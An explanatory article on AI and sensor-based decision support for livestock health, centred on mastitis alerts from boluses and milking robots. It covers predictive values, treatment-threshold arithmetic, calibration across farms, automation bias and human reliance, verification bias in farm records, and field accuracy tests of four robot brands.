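# AI decision support in livestock health: accuracy, reliance and responsibility

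## The tools, and who makes decisions about sick livestock

Decision-support tools in livestock health are programs that give a farmer or vet an alert, a probability, a diagnosis or a treatment suggestion and leave the decision to them. Many belong to precision livestock farming, the continuous automatic monitoring of animals with sensors, cameras or microphones. The first target in dairying was mastitis, an udder inflammation usually caused by bacteria. *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2010) dates the first work on automatic detection to the mid-1980s. The need for it grew after milking robots came on the market in 1992, because nobody stands by to look at the milk during robotic milking.

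Clinical mastitis is common and expensive. De Jong, van der Velden and colleagues (2024), in *Dairy farmers' considerations for antimicrobial treatment of clinical mastitis*, cite a Canadian rate of 19 cases per 100 cows a year, at CA$744 per case. Udder treatments, including those given at the end of a lactation, made up 66% of antimicrobial use on Canadian dairy farms in 2019 and 2020.

### From the sensor to the milk tank

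Some dairy cows carry a bolus, a capsule that sits in the reticulum, a chamber of the stomach, and measures temperature and movement. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026) followed up the alerts from one such product, made by the Austrian firm smaXtec, on nine German farms. Its software compares the readings with the cow's own baseline and alerts the farm to possible mastitis, an udder infection, when the difference looks suspicious. SmaXtec, rather than anyone on the farm, decides what counts as suspicious, and it does not disclose how it weights the readings. Some makers of milking robots leave more of this decision to the customer. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) studied four brands in Bavaria, and farmers could change the thresholds themselves on at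 least two of them.

The stockperson, who milks and handles the cows, inspects the cow after an alert. They draw a little milk from each teat to look for clots, feel the udder for heat and hardness, and often run a California Mastitis Test, in which a reagent thickens milk that contains many white blood cells. On the German farms, this check usually found no clinical mastitis (visible changes in the milk or udder) on the day of the alert. Of 102 alerts, 21 led to an immediate diagnosis. Another 19 cows fell ill within four days, and 62 did not. The stockperson was therefore usually dealing with a cow that had no clear signs but might develop them later in the week.

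The farms treated 39 of the 62 cows that never showed clinical mastitis, giving 32 an anti-inflammatory alone and seven antibiotics. Pries and colleagues point out that early treatment may have prevented some cases, so the seven antibiotic treatments were not necessarily mistakes. The sample also has weaknesses, because smaXtec supplied the contacts for eight of the nine farms and staff reported their own alerts.

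Diagnosis also involves identifying the bacterium responsible, but that result normally arrives too late to help. In Denmark, farmers may treat mastitis without calling the vet, but only with one type of penicillin, and they must send off a milk sample whenever they give antibiotics. Durel, Volhøj and colleagues (2026), in *Unsuitable Decisions and Persistent Infection*, compared 160 treatment decisions by farm staff with the decisions that a reference laboratory's findings would have supported. The two matched in 78 cases (48.8%). Staff withheld antibiotics in 54 of the 123 cases that qualified for them and gave them in 24 of the 37 that did not. When the researchers applied the same treatment rule to cultures from the vets' own clinics, the match rose to 83.3%.

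That higher figure measures a laboratory test more than vets' judgement, because no vet chose a treatment and the culture came after the staff had acted. The benchmark is also debatable, since it assigned antibiotics even to contaminated samples, and two of the four authors work for Virbac, which sells veterinary medicines. Still, the study gives a fair picture of the problem that software makers hope to solve, which is that someone in a milking parlour has to choose a drug without knowing the cause of the illness.

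The vet usually decides earlier, by writing a protocol. German farm staff may give antibiotics only on a vet's prescription or under a valid treatment instruction, for which the vet is accountable under professional rules. In a survey of Danish vets, *Veterinary Treatment Approach and Antibiotic Usage for Clinical Mastitis*, 70 of the 80 who write protocols for farmers often or always prescribed the same one for ordinary mastitis across herds. A cow's prescription may therefore predate her infection. California dairies divided the work similarly in the *2018 Survey of antimicrobial drug use and stewardship practices in adult cows*. Over 90% got information about drugs from a vet, but only 37.9% involved one in deciding which drug to give a sick cow.

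People on the farm therefore decide what to do when an animal falls sick. De Jong and colleagues interviewed 17 farmers on 15 Canadian farms. On farms where people still did the milking, the milkers typically spotted the case and then called or texted the owner or herd manager, who knew the cow's history and made the decision. Some farmers stopped a course of treatment after two or three days, sooner than the label instructed, and others extended it to a week. One always treated cases that appeared on a Thursday or Friday, because the cow would have to stay over the weekend either way.

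EU law requires a check of the milk at every milking and bars the sale of abnormal milk. On farms with milking robots, the robot has to make that check and divert the abnormal milk, one of the few points in the chain where software acts without waiting for a person. After a cow is treated with antibiotics, the farmer must also keep her milk out of the tank for the withdrawal period, the legally required wait before food from a treated animal can be sold.

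If the farmer sends her to slaughter instead, an official vet decides whether the animal may become food and whether it needs a residue test, under the UK Food Standards Agency's *Manual for Official Controls*. In the UK, the farmer declares any disease or medicine residue that could affect the safety of the meat. Business Companion, a guide to trading law, calls the document containing this declaration food chain information. The vet, who acts for the food authority at the slaughterhouse, reads the document and inspects the live animal.

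### Four families of tool

Sensor alerts are the most familiar kind of tool. Milking robots rely mainly on the electrical conductivity of milk, which rises when inflammation makes the udder's blood vessels leaky and salts pass into the milk. One GEA list in the Bavarian study showed cows whose quarters differed in conductivity by 30% or more, while Lely's default settings picked up, among other things, a 20% change from the last milking or the three-day average. Some systems add cell counts, milk yield or colour. None of the four manufacturers gave Bausewein and colleagues a definition of clinical mastitis, and their lists point only to a possible udder problem. An alert of this sort is a reason to look at a cow, but it does not identify a disease or recommend a drug.

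Image and sound models learn from labelled examples. Most image models are convolutional neural networks. Their early layers of filters detect edges and textures, and later layers combine these into a score for each possible class, such as "clots" or "no clots". *In-Line Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Identifying Clots in Milk* applies such a network to pictures of milk. Sound models classify barn recordings in a similar way, for instance by separating coughs from other noise. There is less evidence on these models for livestock than for pets. Of the 39 studies in *Review of applications of deep learning in veterinary diagnostics and animal health* (2025), 64% concerned dogs and 20% cats. The review probably underrepresents farm work, because it searched a single biomedical database and excluded studies that used networks only to locate objects in an image.

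Older diagnostic programs contain knowledge that experts wrote down. Several of the Canadian farmers diagnosed "coliform" mastitis (from *E. coli* and its relatives) from a hard quarter with watery milk, without a culture to confirm it. A rule-based program makes the same inference explicitly. A program built on Bayes' rule also uses probabilities. Suppose coliforms cause 30 of every 100 cases on a farm, and watery milk appears in 60% of those cases and 20% of the rest. Then 18 coliform cases and 14 others will have watery milk, so the sign raises the probability of coliforms from 30% to 18/32, or about 56%. The user can inspect every step and dispute every input.

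Language-model assistants answer questions asked in ordinary words, using statistical patterns learned from very large amounts of text. A review from January 2026, *Toward smart health monitoring*, describes livestock diagnosis as moving from rule-based systems towards these models. Another from September, *The evolution of large language models and their impact on animal sciences*, describes a more limited role for them, summarising and explaining what other monitoring systems have calculated. Some use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search first finds passages in a chosen library (medicine data sheets, for example) and the model bases its answer on them. Practices in the British group XLVets have tried language models for triage, according to Vet Times' *Richard Susskind speaks at XLVets AI in Practice event* (2026). Farmers also use them directly. Tim Gordon, an AI adviser who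 keeps sheep in Cumbria, described his as a "thinking partner" at the National Farmers' Union conference in February 2026. Attendees at the same session were told that such systems can sound confident when they are wrong, according to FarmingUK's *AI won't replace farmers — but it may replace tasks, NFU told*.

### What sets livestock apart

Farmers often make treatment decisions for a whole herd or, in poultry, a whole house, where medicine goes into the shared drinking water. A doctor, by contrast, treats one patient, and a pet's vet usually treats one animal whose owner wants to keep it. Even a decision about a single cow depends on the rest of the herd. One Canadian farmer either shipped cows with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a stubborn udder infection, or kept milking them, depending on how the farm's production compared with its milk quota that month. The same alert could therefore lead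 to opposite decisions from one month to the next, each reasonable to the person making it.

Farmers openly consider money when deciding whether to treat an animal. Pet owners also worry about bills, but they do not usually price a replacement. The farmers whom de Jong and colleagues interviewed weighed the chance of cure against a cow's yield, pregnancy and record of earlier infections, and culling was always an option. "First lactation heifers should have zero issues," said one farmer, who would rather send such young cows away than treat them. Affection also mattered, and another farmer admitted that a cow he liked had a good chance of a second course of treatment. A tool that reports only the probability of disease leaves out most of these factors.

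Treatment decisions for livestock also affect the food chain. A farmer who gives a cow an antibiotic pays for the drug, loses milk that could have been sold, and has fewer options afterwards. In Denmark, for example, an untreated cow can go straight to slaughter, but a treated one has to wait. Wrong advice about a cow, unlike wrong advice about a dog, can affect people who drink the milk as well as the animal and its owner.

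The last difference is who buys the software. At a panel on this question at the British Cattle Veterinary Association's congress in November 2026, Paul Horwood, UK head of farm at the veterinary group Inspiring Vet Care, said that developers sell to vets in small-animal practice but often target the farmer as the customer on farms. He warned that vets who don't get involved could end up "sitting in a cul-de-sac writing prescriptions" (Vet Times, 2026). *Vets at risk of being bypassed by AI use on farms* (Simpson, 2025) reports that he made the same argument at the London Vet Show a year earlier. Horwood's employer sells vets' time, so he has a commercial interest in the issue, but the German study supports his account. Its alerts went to farm staff, and seven of the nine farms used them as their main way of finding mastitis.

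Robert Hyde of the University of Nottingham told the same congress that farm vets see "0.03%" of their animals' lives, or about two and a half hours a year. Hyde co-founded Vet Vision AI and benefits from demand for continuous monitoring, and the news report doesn't explain how the figure was derived, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. A vet's protocols also affect many cows the vet never sees. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, farm staff and their machines would still do nearly all the monitoring.

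### Words for accuracy and for trust

Sensitivity is the share of sick animals that a tool flags. If ten cows have clots in their milk and the robot lists eight, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy animals that the tool does not flag, so a robot that wrongly lists 20 of 200 healthy cows has a specificity of 90%. Calculating either figure requires checking both flagged and unflagged animals against a reference standard, an examination whose result is treated as the truth. The Bavarian technicians did this by checking the udder of every cow in milk. Pries and colleagues had no daily examinations of the cows without alerts, so they could report only the positive predictive value, the share of flagged animals that are sick (40 of 102).

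Calibration has two meanings. A calibrated probability matches how often the predicted event happens. If a program gives 50 cows a 30% chance of coliform mastitis, the laboratory should find coliforms in about 15. Calibrated reliance means that the user follows advice when it is likely to be right and overrides it when it is likely to be wrong. For example, a stockperson might fetch the cow after an ordinary temperature alert, but check the weather first when half the barn sets off alerts on a very hot afternoon. Calibrated probabilities make this easier, whereas a bare alert from a secret formula gives the user little basis for judging whether to follow it.

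Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, and it produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when a milker gives antibiotics to a cow with normal milk and a soft, cool udder because an alert indicated mastitis. In an omission error, the person misses what the machine did not flag, as when nobody checks a cow with clots in her milk because she is not on the list. An omission does not necessarily harm the cow. One Canadian farmer who used to treat every cow with clots no longer saw all of them after installing robots, and concluded that the cows were fine and that not every case needed treatment.

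Under-reliance is the opposite failing, ignoring advice that is good enough to act on. For example, after a week of finding nothing wrong, a farmer might stop checking the cows on the alert list and miss one with severe mastitis. How serious a mistake it is to ignore alerts depends on the farm. On one of the German farms only one alert out of 17 was correct, while on another all nine were. These are small numbers, but a farmer who ignored every alert would have dismissed one real case on the first farm and nine on the second.

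## The arithmetic of alerts, treatment thresholds and reliance

### How many alerts are true

The share of alerts that are true depends on how common the disease is as well as on the tool. In a hypothetical herd of 1,000 cows where 1% have mastitis on a given day, 10 are sick and 990 are healthy. A tool with 80% sensitivity flags eight of the sick cows and misses two. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags about 10 healthy cows, and 45% of its alerts are true. If its specificity is 95%, it flags about 50 healthy cows, and only 14% of its alerts are true.

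Bayes' rule gives the general form. If p is the share of cows that are sick, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

positive predictive value = Se·p / [Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p)]

The same rule is easier to use with odds, the chance that a cow is sick divided by the chance that she is not. The odds in this herd start at 1 to 99, and an alert multiplies them by Se/(1 − Sp). That multiplier is 80 for the first tool and 16 for the second, because the second tool's specificity is only four points lower.

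Hogeveen and colleagues cite a target of 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity from an annex to the international standard for automatic milking, whose recommendations were still under discussion in 2010. They also put clinical mastitis at about four cases per 10,000 milkings. At that rate, a tool that just meets the target produces about three true alerts and 100 false ones per 10,000 milkings, so roughly 3% of its alerts are true. For half of them to be true, its specificity would have to reach 99.97%. Because the share of true alerts depends on how common the disease is, Hogeveen and colleagues proposed also counting false alerts per 1,000 milkings. This number hardly changes from herd to herd, and the target allows up to ten.

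The figure also depends on the time window in which an alert can be confirmed. On the German farms in the previous section, the share of correct alerts nearly doubled when the count included the next four days. Hogeveen and colleagues found published studies with windows of up to 17 days. A long window makes the tool look better than it is, because a farmer who finds normal milk today will regard the alert as false regardless of what happens two weeks later.

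Limiting alerts to cows at higher risk can raise the share that are true. In *The Importance of Low Daily Risk for the Prediction of Treatment Events*, Post, Rietz and colleagues (2021) tested models that predicted mastitis treatments on three German farms. Only 7% of the alerts were true. The share rose to 20% when the researchers kept only alerts for cows that had already needed mastitis treatment, but this filter excludes any cow with her first infection.

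### When treatment pays

Whether to treat a flagged cow depends on what the farmer loses by treating a healthy cow and gains by treating a sick one. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer published the break-even calculation in 1975 and extended it to diagnostic tests in 1980. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out both versions. Call the net harm of treating a healthy animal H and the net benefit of treating a sick one B. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p·B on average and loses (1 − p)·H. These are equal when

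p = H / (H + B)

and treatment pays above that probability. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which makes it plain that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

Suppose that treating a healthy cow with antibiotics wastes €50 in medicine and discarded milk, while treating a sick cow gains €200 after costs (both figures are invented). Treatment is then worthwhile on average if the cow's chance of being sick is above a threshold of 50/250, or 20%. A farmer relying on the alert alone should therefore treat cows flagged by the 99% tool, which are 45% likely to be sick, but not those flagged by the 95% tool, which are 14% likely to be sick.

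Farmers can usually look at the milk first. Suppose this check costs €2 in labour, finds 90% of sick cows and wrongly picks out 5% of healthy ones. The table gives the average gain per cow, compared with leaving her alone.

| Cow (invented figures) | Probability of mastitis | Treat at once | Inspect, then treat if positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, 99% specificity | 45% | +€62 | +€77 |
| Flagged, 95% specificity | 14% | −€15 | +€21 |
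| Any cow in the herd, no tool | 1% | −€48 | −€3 |
| Not flagged | 0.2% | −€50 | −€4 |

Inspection is the best choice for both kinds of alert. With the €2 added to the formulas in de Rooij and colleagues, it beats the alternatives when the probability is between about 2.5% and 67%. The herd average of 1% is below that range, so inspecting every cow would cost more than it gained. The alerts are useful because they identify a few cows worth inspecting, and even the poorer tool does that. The calculation assumes that inspection is as accurate on flagged cows as on others.

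An inspection can only find signs that have already appeared, and nearly half of the German cows that developed clinical mastitis had none on the day of the alert. For a cow without signs, the farmer has to judge whether she will fall ill and whether early treatment would prevent it. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the standard formula is wrong for this decision because it counts the illness twice, in the probability and in the benefit. Their alternative takes the underlying condition as given and sets a threshold for the risk of the event. The threshold is the ratio of the harm of treatment to the harm of the event, divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. In an invented example, an anti-inflammatory costs €15 in all, a clinical case costs €250 and the drug prevents one case in five, so the threshold is 0.06/0.2, or 30%. Among the German cows without signs on the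 first day, 19 of 81 (23%) fell ill. Treating all of them would lose money at these prices, although the true risk without treatment may have been higher, since many of the cows had received some treatment.

The threshold falls when the animal is in danger. If treatment saves a severely ill cow worth €1,000, the same €50 of harm gives a threshold of about 5%. A study of tuberculosis in HIV patients, reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, found the same pattern in doctors' answers to hypothetical cases. The answers implied a threshold of 3.4% for unstable hospital patients and about 80% for stable ones.

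In the same review, formulas based on death and illness put the treatment threshold for one form of tuberculosis at 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors mind the harm they cause more than the harm they fail to prevent. Another, which the reviewers favour, is that the formulas leave out drawbacks of overtreatment that are hard to measure. These figures come from human medicine, but the same difficulty applies to livestock. Any program that recommends treatment above a fixed probability relies on someone's estimate of H and B, and a farmer who rejects the recommendation may agree with the diagnosis but disagree with those estimates.

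Antibiotic resistance is a cost that falls mostly on other people. Suppose that each course imposes €25 of it, again an invented figure. Resistance can develop whether or not the cow was sick, so the harm of treating a healthy cow rises to €75 and the benefit of treating a sick one falls to €175. If R is the resistance cost, the threshold becomes

p = (H + R) / (H + B)

or 30% in this case. Between 20% and 30%, treatment pays for the farmer and costs society more than it gains. Curing a contagious infection also protects the other cows, but most of that benefit goes to the same farmer and already belongs in B.

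R is hard to estimate. *How externalities impact an evaluation of strategies to prevent antimicrobial resistance*, a paper on human health care, reports that economic evaluations have largely ignored it. Including R makes a check before treatment more valuable. In the invented herd, it raises the highest probability at which inspection is still the best choice from 67% to 78%. *Cost-effectiveness of point-of-care C-Reactive Protein test compared to current clinical practice* found an effect in the same direction for a blood test that guides antibiotic prescribing in Afghan patients. Counting resistance cut the cost per additional correctly treated patient from $11.22 to $9.60.

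### Stated probabilities on a new farm

A threshold is useful only if the probability the farmer compares with it is accurate. Analysts can check this with a reliability curve. They group cases by the probability the program gave them, then plot the share that turned out sick against that probability. If the program is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If it gave 100 cows a 20% chance of being sick and 10 were, that point lies below the diagonal because the program overstated the risk.

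The Brier score measures a program's error as the average squared difference between the probability of illness it gives each cow and the outcome (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), so lower is better. A sick cow given 80% has a squared difference of 0.04, and a healthy cow given 30% has one of 0.09.

Calibration alone does not make a program useful. Suppose two invented programs assess 1,000 cows, of which 100 are sick. Program A gives every cow a 10% chance of being sick. Program B gives 50% to 100 cows, half of them sick, and about 6% to the other 900, of which 50 are sick. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A does not separate sick cows from healthy ones. Its Brier score is 0.090, against 0.072 for B, and lower is better. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that every measure in the Brier score's family splits into a part for calibration and a part for how well the program separates cases. Scores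 from herds with different amounts of disease are not comparable. Where only 1% of cows are sick, a program that gives every cow 1% scores 0.0099, far lower than B, even though it is as useless as A for finding the sick ones.

Now move program B to a farm where 2% of cows are sick. It still says 50%, but that figure includes the 10% rate in the data that its developers used. The correction takes the old rate out and puts the new one in:

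1. A stated 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The odds before any sensor reading were 1 to 9, so the readings multiplied them by 9.
2. On the new farm the odds start at 1 to 49.
3. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 49, which is a probability of about 16%.

Counting cows gives the same answer. Program B put half of the sick cows and 5.6% of the healthy ones in its 50% group. On the new farm, with 20 sick cows and 980 healthy ones, that group would contain 10 sick cows and about 54 healthy ones, so about 16% of the group would be sick. With the invented prices above, the treatment threshold is 20%, so the correction moves the cow from well above the threshold to just below it.

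This problem can arise even if no farm is unusual. Developers often add sick animals to their data, or remove healthy ones, because a program learns little from a few cases. Post and colleagues note that many dairy models are trained on such datasets. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same practice in medicine and recommends the same correction by Bayes' rule, which does not require rebuilding the model.

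The correction assumes that sick cows produce the same pattern of readings on the old farm and the new one, that healthy cows do too, and that only the proportion of sick cows may differ. Statisticians call this label shift. The assumption would fail if most infections on the old farm caused fever and most on the new farm did not, or if hot weather raised the temperature of healthy cows on only one farm. Adjusting the prior odds cannot correct for such differences. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which sets out a correction procedure for medical images, still treats a test on data from the new site as indispensable.

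The new farm's disease rate may also be unknown. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) revived an older method that estimates it from the program's output. The method starts with a guess at the rate, corrects every cow's probability accordingly, takes the average as the next guess, and repeats until the figure settles. It relies on calibrated probabilities, which modern neural networks often lack, so the authors recalibrate first. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), worse calibration gave worse estimates, but they were still far closer to the true rate than with no correction.

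### When advice improves decisions

An accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people reject some good advice and follow some bad advice. Let a be the share of cases in which the tool's advice is right. Let p1 be the person's accuracy when the advice is right, and p0 their accuracy when it is wrong. The accuracy of person and tool together is then

a·p1 + (1 − a)·p0

If the person's accuracy without the tool is h, the tool helps when this sum exceeds h. Setting the two equal and solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

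a = (h − p0) / (p1 − p0)

Suppose a vet is right in 70% of cases alone, in 90% with correct advice and in 30% with wrong advice. The last figure is below 70% because the vet abandons some correct decisions after wrong advice. To improve the vet's accuracy, a tool must be right more than 67% of the time ((0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30)). A tool that is right 60% of the time lowers the vet's accuracy to 66%, and one that is right 80% of the time raises it to 78%.

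That 78% is still lower than the tool's own 80%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a tool together do better than either alone. With these figures, that happens only if the tool's accuracy is between 67% and 75%. Above 75%, the vet loses more by overruling correct advice than they gain by catching errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) lists many studies in which people working with a tool did worse than the tool alone.

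The break-even accuracy depends on the user's habits. If the vet stops checking and p0 falls from 30% to 10%, the tool has to be right 75% of the time to do no harm. The three inputs need to be measured for the people and task in question, as in the experiments discussed later.

Aviation researchers have looked for a general break-even point, but their estimates are not safe standards for a barn. Wickens and Dixon put it at 70% in 2007, with a confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration using stricter methods and got 65%, with a wider interval of 39% to 72%. They urged caution because only two of their 12 studies showed automation making performance worse, and both came from one research group. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a break-even point.

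Rein and colleagues also had trouble defining "accuracy". The air traffic warning system they assessed passed their 65% mark when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and failed when they counted none. Accuracy figures for livestock alerts have the same problem. Where 1% of cows are sick, a tool that never raises an alert is 99% accurate. The reliance formula is therefore more informative when calculated separately for sick and healthy cows, with each kind of error weighted by its consequences.

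How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. Suppose a tool gives a farmer 30 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them right, and the farmer follows 20. If the farmer rejects the ten wrong ones, all 30 decisions are correct, but if the farmer rejects ten right ones, only ten decisions are correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses the same proportions and calculates that decision accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%.

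When a maker claims that a new display improves decisions, it matters whether users have become better at spotting the tool's mistakes or only readier to agree with it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Showing separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants had become readier to agree with the tool, but no better at spotting its mistakes. Agreeing more often made them more accurate because the tool was usually right, and the same display on a tool that was usually wrong could have made their decisions worse.

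### Cases missing from the records

Farm records are an obvious source of the accuracy and disease figures that these calculations need, but if staff examine only flagged animals, the records omit the cases that the tool missed. In the invented herd with the 99% tool, staff examine 18 flagged cows and find eight sick. Nobody examines the other two sick cows. The tool has caught all eight cases in the records, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 80%.

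If the analyst uses only examined cows, specificity appears to be zero, because every healthy cow in that group had an alert. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same errors in human patients, with sensitivity too high and specificity too low. Counting every unexamined cow as healthy brings specificity back to about 99% but leaves sensitivity at 100%. Some missed cows will get worse until somebody notices them, so sensitivity is likely to be most overstated for mild cases.

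If the maker retrains the system on these records and labels unexamined cows as healthy, the two missed cows will count as healthy examples, and the next version may be less likely to flag cows like them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work in human medicine showing that unequal testing produces biased training data in this way.

Treatment distorts the records too. If a farmer treats a flagged cow early and she stays well, the alert is recorded as false even if it was right. This may have happened on the farms that Pries and colleagues studied, where 79 of the 102 alerts led to some treatment. A tool can also seem to get worse because people use it. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) explains that when doctors stop ordering tests whose results a model can predict, they test only the hard cases, and the model scores worse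 on those.

The remedy is to examine a random sample of unflagged animals, but a small sample may not be enough. The invented herd has 982 unflagged cows, two of them sick. If staff check 100, there is an 81% chance that they find neither sick cow, and the estimated sensitivity stays at 100%. If they find one, she represents about ten sick cows among the unflagged, and the estimate drops to 45%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports the same weakness in simulations where a test missed few cases. Pooling results across farms helps, because 100 random checks on each of 50 similar farms should find about ten missed cases, enough for a rough estimate.

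## Accuracy tests of sensors and cameras

### How developers build and test a tool

Developers first choose what the tool should detect and which examination will determine whether an animal has it. "Mastitis" can mean clots in the milk, a high cell count, bacteria in a culture or a farmer's decision to treat, and the same tool will score differently against each. The examination also has to be independent of the tool. Khatun, Thomson and colleagues, who built a mastitis model for milking robots at the University of Sydney, confirmed cases by inspecting udder quarters that had already shown raised conductivity. Because robots rely on the same signal, a sick cow with normal conductivity was unlikely to be counted as a missed case. This is an example of the verification bias described in the previous section.

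Somebody then labels each animal, milking or picture as sick or healthy. Doubtful cases are a problem because an infection can alter a sensor reading before a person can see anything wrong. Hogeveen and colleagues found that some developers left doubtful cases out of both the training data and the test. If a tool wrongly flags two of 80 clearly healthy cows and eight of 20 doubtful ones that turn out to be healthy, its specificity is 90% on all 100 cows, but 97.5% if the testers drop the doubtful ones. Dropping records with missing readings also makes a tool look more accurate than it is. If it finds 80% of sick cows when its sensors work, and the sensors fail at one milking in ten, it will find only 72% in the barn.

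Next, the developers divide the data into training data and test data. If they divide individual milkings at random, a cow's Monday milking may end up in the training data and her Tuesday milking in the test data. Her readings change little overnight, so the program can score well by recognising the cow rather than the disease. Keeping all of a cow's records together in one set prevents this. But cows in the same barn still share their feed, their robot and the people who label their data, and the program may pick up those patterns too. Testing on whole farms left out of the training data is safer. Many developers in Hogeveen and colleagues' review used separate data for testing but took it from the same herd, often a research herd with better records than an ordinary farm.

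Small numbers of sick animals also make accuracy estimates less certain. One model in that review, by Nielen and colleagues, was based on 13 cases of clinical mastitis. If a tool finds 12 of 13 cases, its measured sensitivity is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%.

Most tools calculate a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more sick animals but also flags more healthy ones. Developers should choose the threshold before the final test. If they try many thresholds on the test data and report only the best result, part of the reported accuracy will be due to chance.

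Researchers must also choose the time window in which an alert counts as correct. Across 16 papers published since 1992, sensitivity ranged from 47% to 100% and specificity from 69% to 99.8%. Hogeveen and colleagues attributed much of this variation to the choice of time window and recommended a window of no more than 48 hours. No model in those papers met their targets.

External validation means testing a finished tool on farms or animals that were not used to build it. Khatun and colleagues built their model on 358 cows, then tested it on 311 cows from the same farm in a different year and 568 from another farm. Using both test sets helps distinguish a model that becomes less accurate over time from one that works only on the farm where it was developed.

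A test result applies only to the software version tested. When a maker changes the software, it can run the new version on stored readings from animals whose health is already known and compare the alerts. The maker also needs new examinations of animals on farms, because herds, feed and sensors change too.

### Milking robots on 114 Bavarian farms

Bausewein and colleagues tested milking robots from four manufacturers on working farms. Between September 2019 and August 2020, pairs of technicians from the Bavarian Animal Health Services visited 114 farms with 126 robots, once each. They downloaded each robot's data, then examined every cow it milked. A cow counted as having clinical mastitis if the milk from any quarter looked abnormal. The technicians examined 7,411 cows, and the researchers could match about 7,100 of them to usable robot data. Of these, 239 (3.4%) had clinical mastitis.

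The researchers used the manufacturers' general udder-health lists as the alerts. DeLaval's robots combine conductivity, blood in the milk and the time since the last milking into an index. The company advises checking cows when the index reaches 1.4 and treats 2.0 as an acute warning. Lely has an action list of cows with new warning signs in the past 24 hours, and a monitor list that keeps each cow until she has a milking without warning signs. The last column of the table gives predictive values calculated from the published results with the formula in the previous section.

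| Manufacturer and alert | Cows (cases) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval, index of 1.4 or more | 1,831 (70) | 61.4% | 89.3% | 19% |
| DeLaval, index of 2.0 or more | 1,831 (70) | 31.4% | 97.2% | 31% |
| GEA, difference between quarters | 1,616 (54) | 75.9% | 79.2% | 11% |
| GEA, change within a quarter | 1,616 (54) | 48.2% | 93.5% | 20% |
| GEA, both signs together | 1,616 (54) | 38.9% | 94.9% | 21% |
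| Lely, monitor list | 2,076 (78) | 78.2% | 86.2% | 18% |
| Lely, action list | 2,076 (78) | 28.2% | 94.9% | 18% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood, conductivity alert | 1,545 (37) | 67.6% | 92.2% | 18% |

On an average GEA farm in the study, with 57 cows in milk, GEA's most sensitive list would include about 13 cows, of which one or two would have abnormal milk. The farmer would have to find and check all 13, which may still be worthwhile given the earlier calculation of inspection costs.

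In the two DeLaval rows, raising the threshold from 1.4 to 2.0 cuts the number of alerts from about 231 to 71 and raises the share that are true from 19% to 31%, but it also increases the number of missed cases from 27 to 48. A farmer's own experience can be misleading because the farmer sees the alerts but not the missed cases. If a software update raised the threshold without notice, it would probably seem like an improvement.

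Bausewein and colleagues concluded that the robots detected clinical mastitis well enough, but that their specificity was too low. Their standard for sensitivity was lenient, because they counted a brand as meeting a target if its 95% confidence interval included that target. Three of the four brands therefore met the 80% target, although every measured sensitivity was below it. Lemmer-Fullwood met it with 67.6% because it had only 37 cases, which gave an interval from 50% to 82%. With twice as many cases and the same sensitivity, the interval would have ended below 80%. A better argument for the robots is that human milkers find only about 80% of clinical cases, according to an estimate Bausewein and colleagues cite, which is close to the best results in the table.

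None of the alerts reached the 99% specificity in ISO 20966, the international standard mentioned earlier. Sources differ on the standard's minimum sensitivity. Bausewein and colleagues give it as 70%, Hogeveen and colleagues as 80% and *In-Line Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Identifying Clots in Milk* as 90%. The last two cite a draft, which may explain part of the difference. ISO published the standard as *Automatic milking installations* in 2007 and confirmed it in October 2023. The contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, labels the relevant annex "informative" and describes it as an example of test methods. An informative annex offers guidance, so a robot that misses these figures does not breach a binding requirement.

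In *Field validation of protocols developed to evaluate in-line mastitis detection systems*, Kamphuis, Dela Rue and Eastwood proposed replacing minimum targets with sensitivity figures at a range of false-alert rates. This would be more useful to buyers because they could compare two brands at the same false-alert rate. In the Bavarian table, Lely's monitor list finds more sick cows than the Lemmer-Fullwood alert but also flags more healthy ones, so buyers can't tell from the table which brand would do better at the same false-alert rate.

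Some of the false alerts were probably for infected cows. Cows with normal-looking milk were much more likely to appear on a list if their cell counts exceeded 100,000 per millilitre at two monthly tests in a row, a sign of infection without visible changes. These alerts were wrong for a farmer deciding whether to discard milk that day, but they could be useful for keeping track of infection in the herd.

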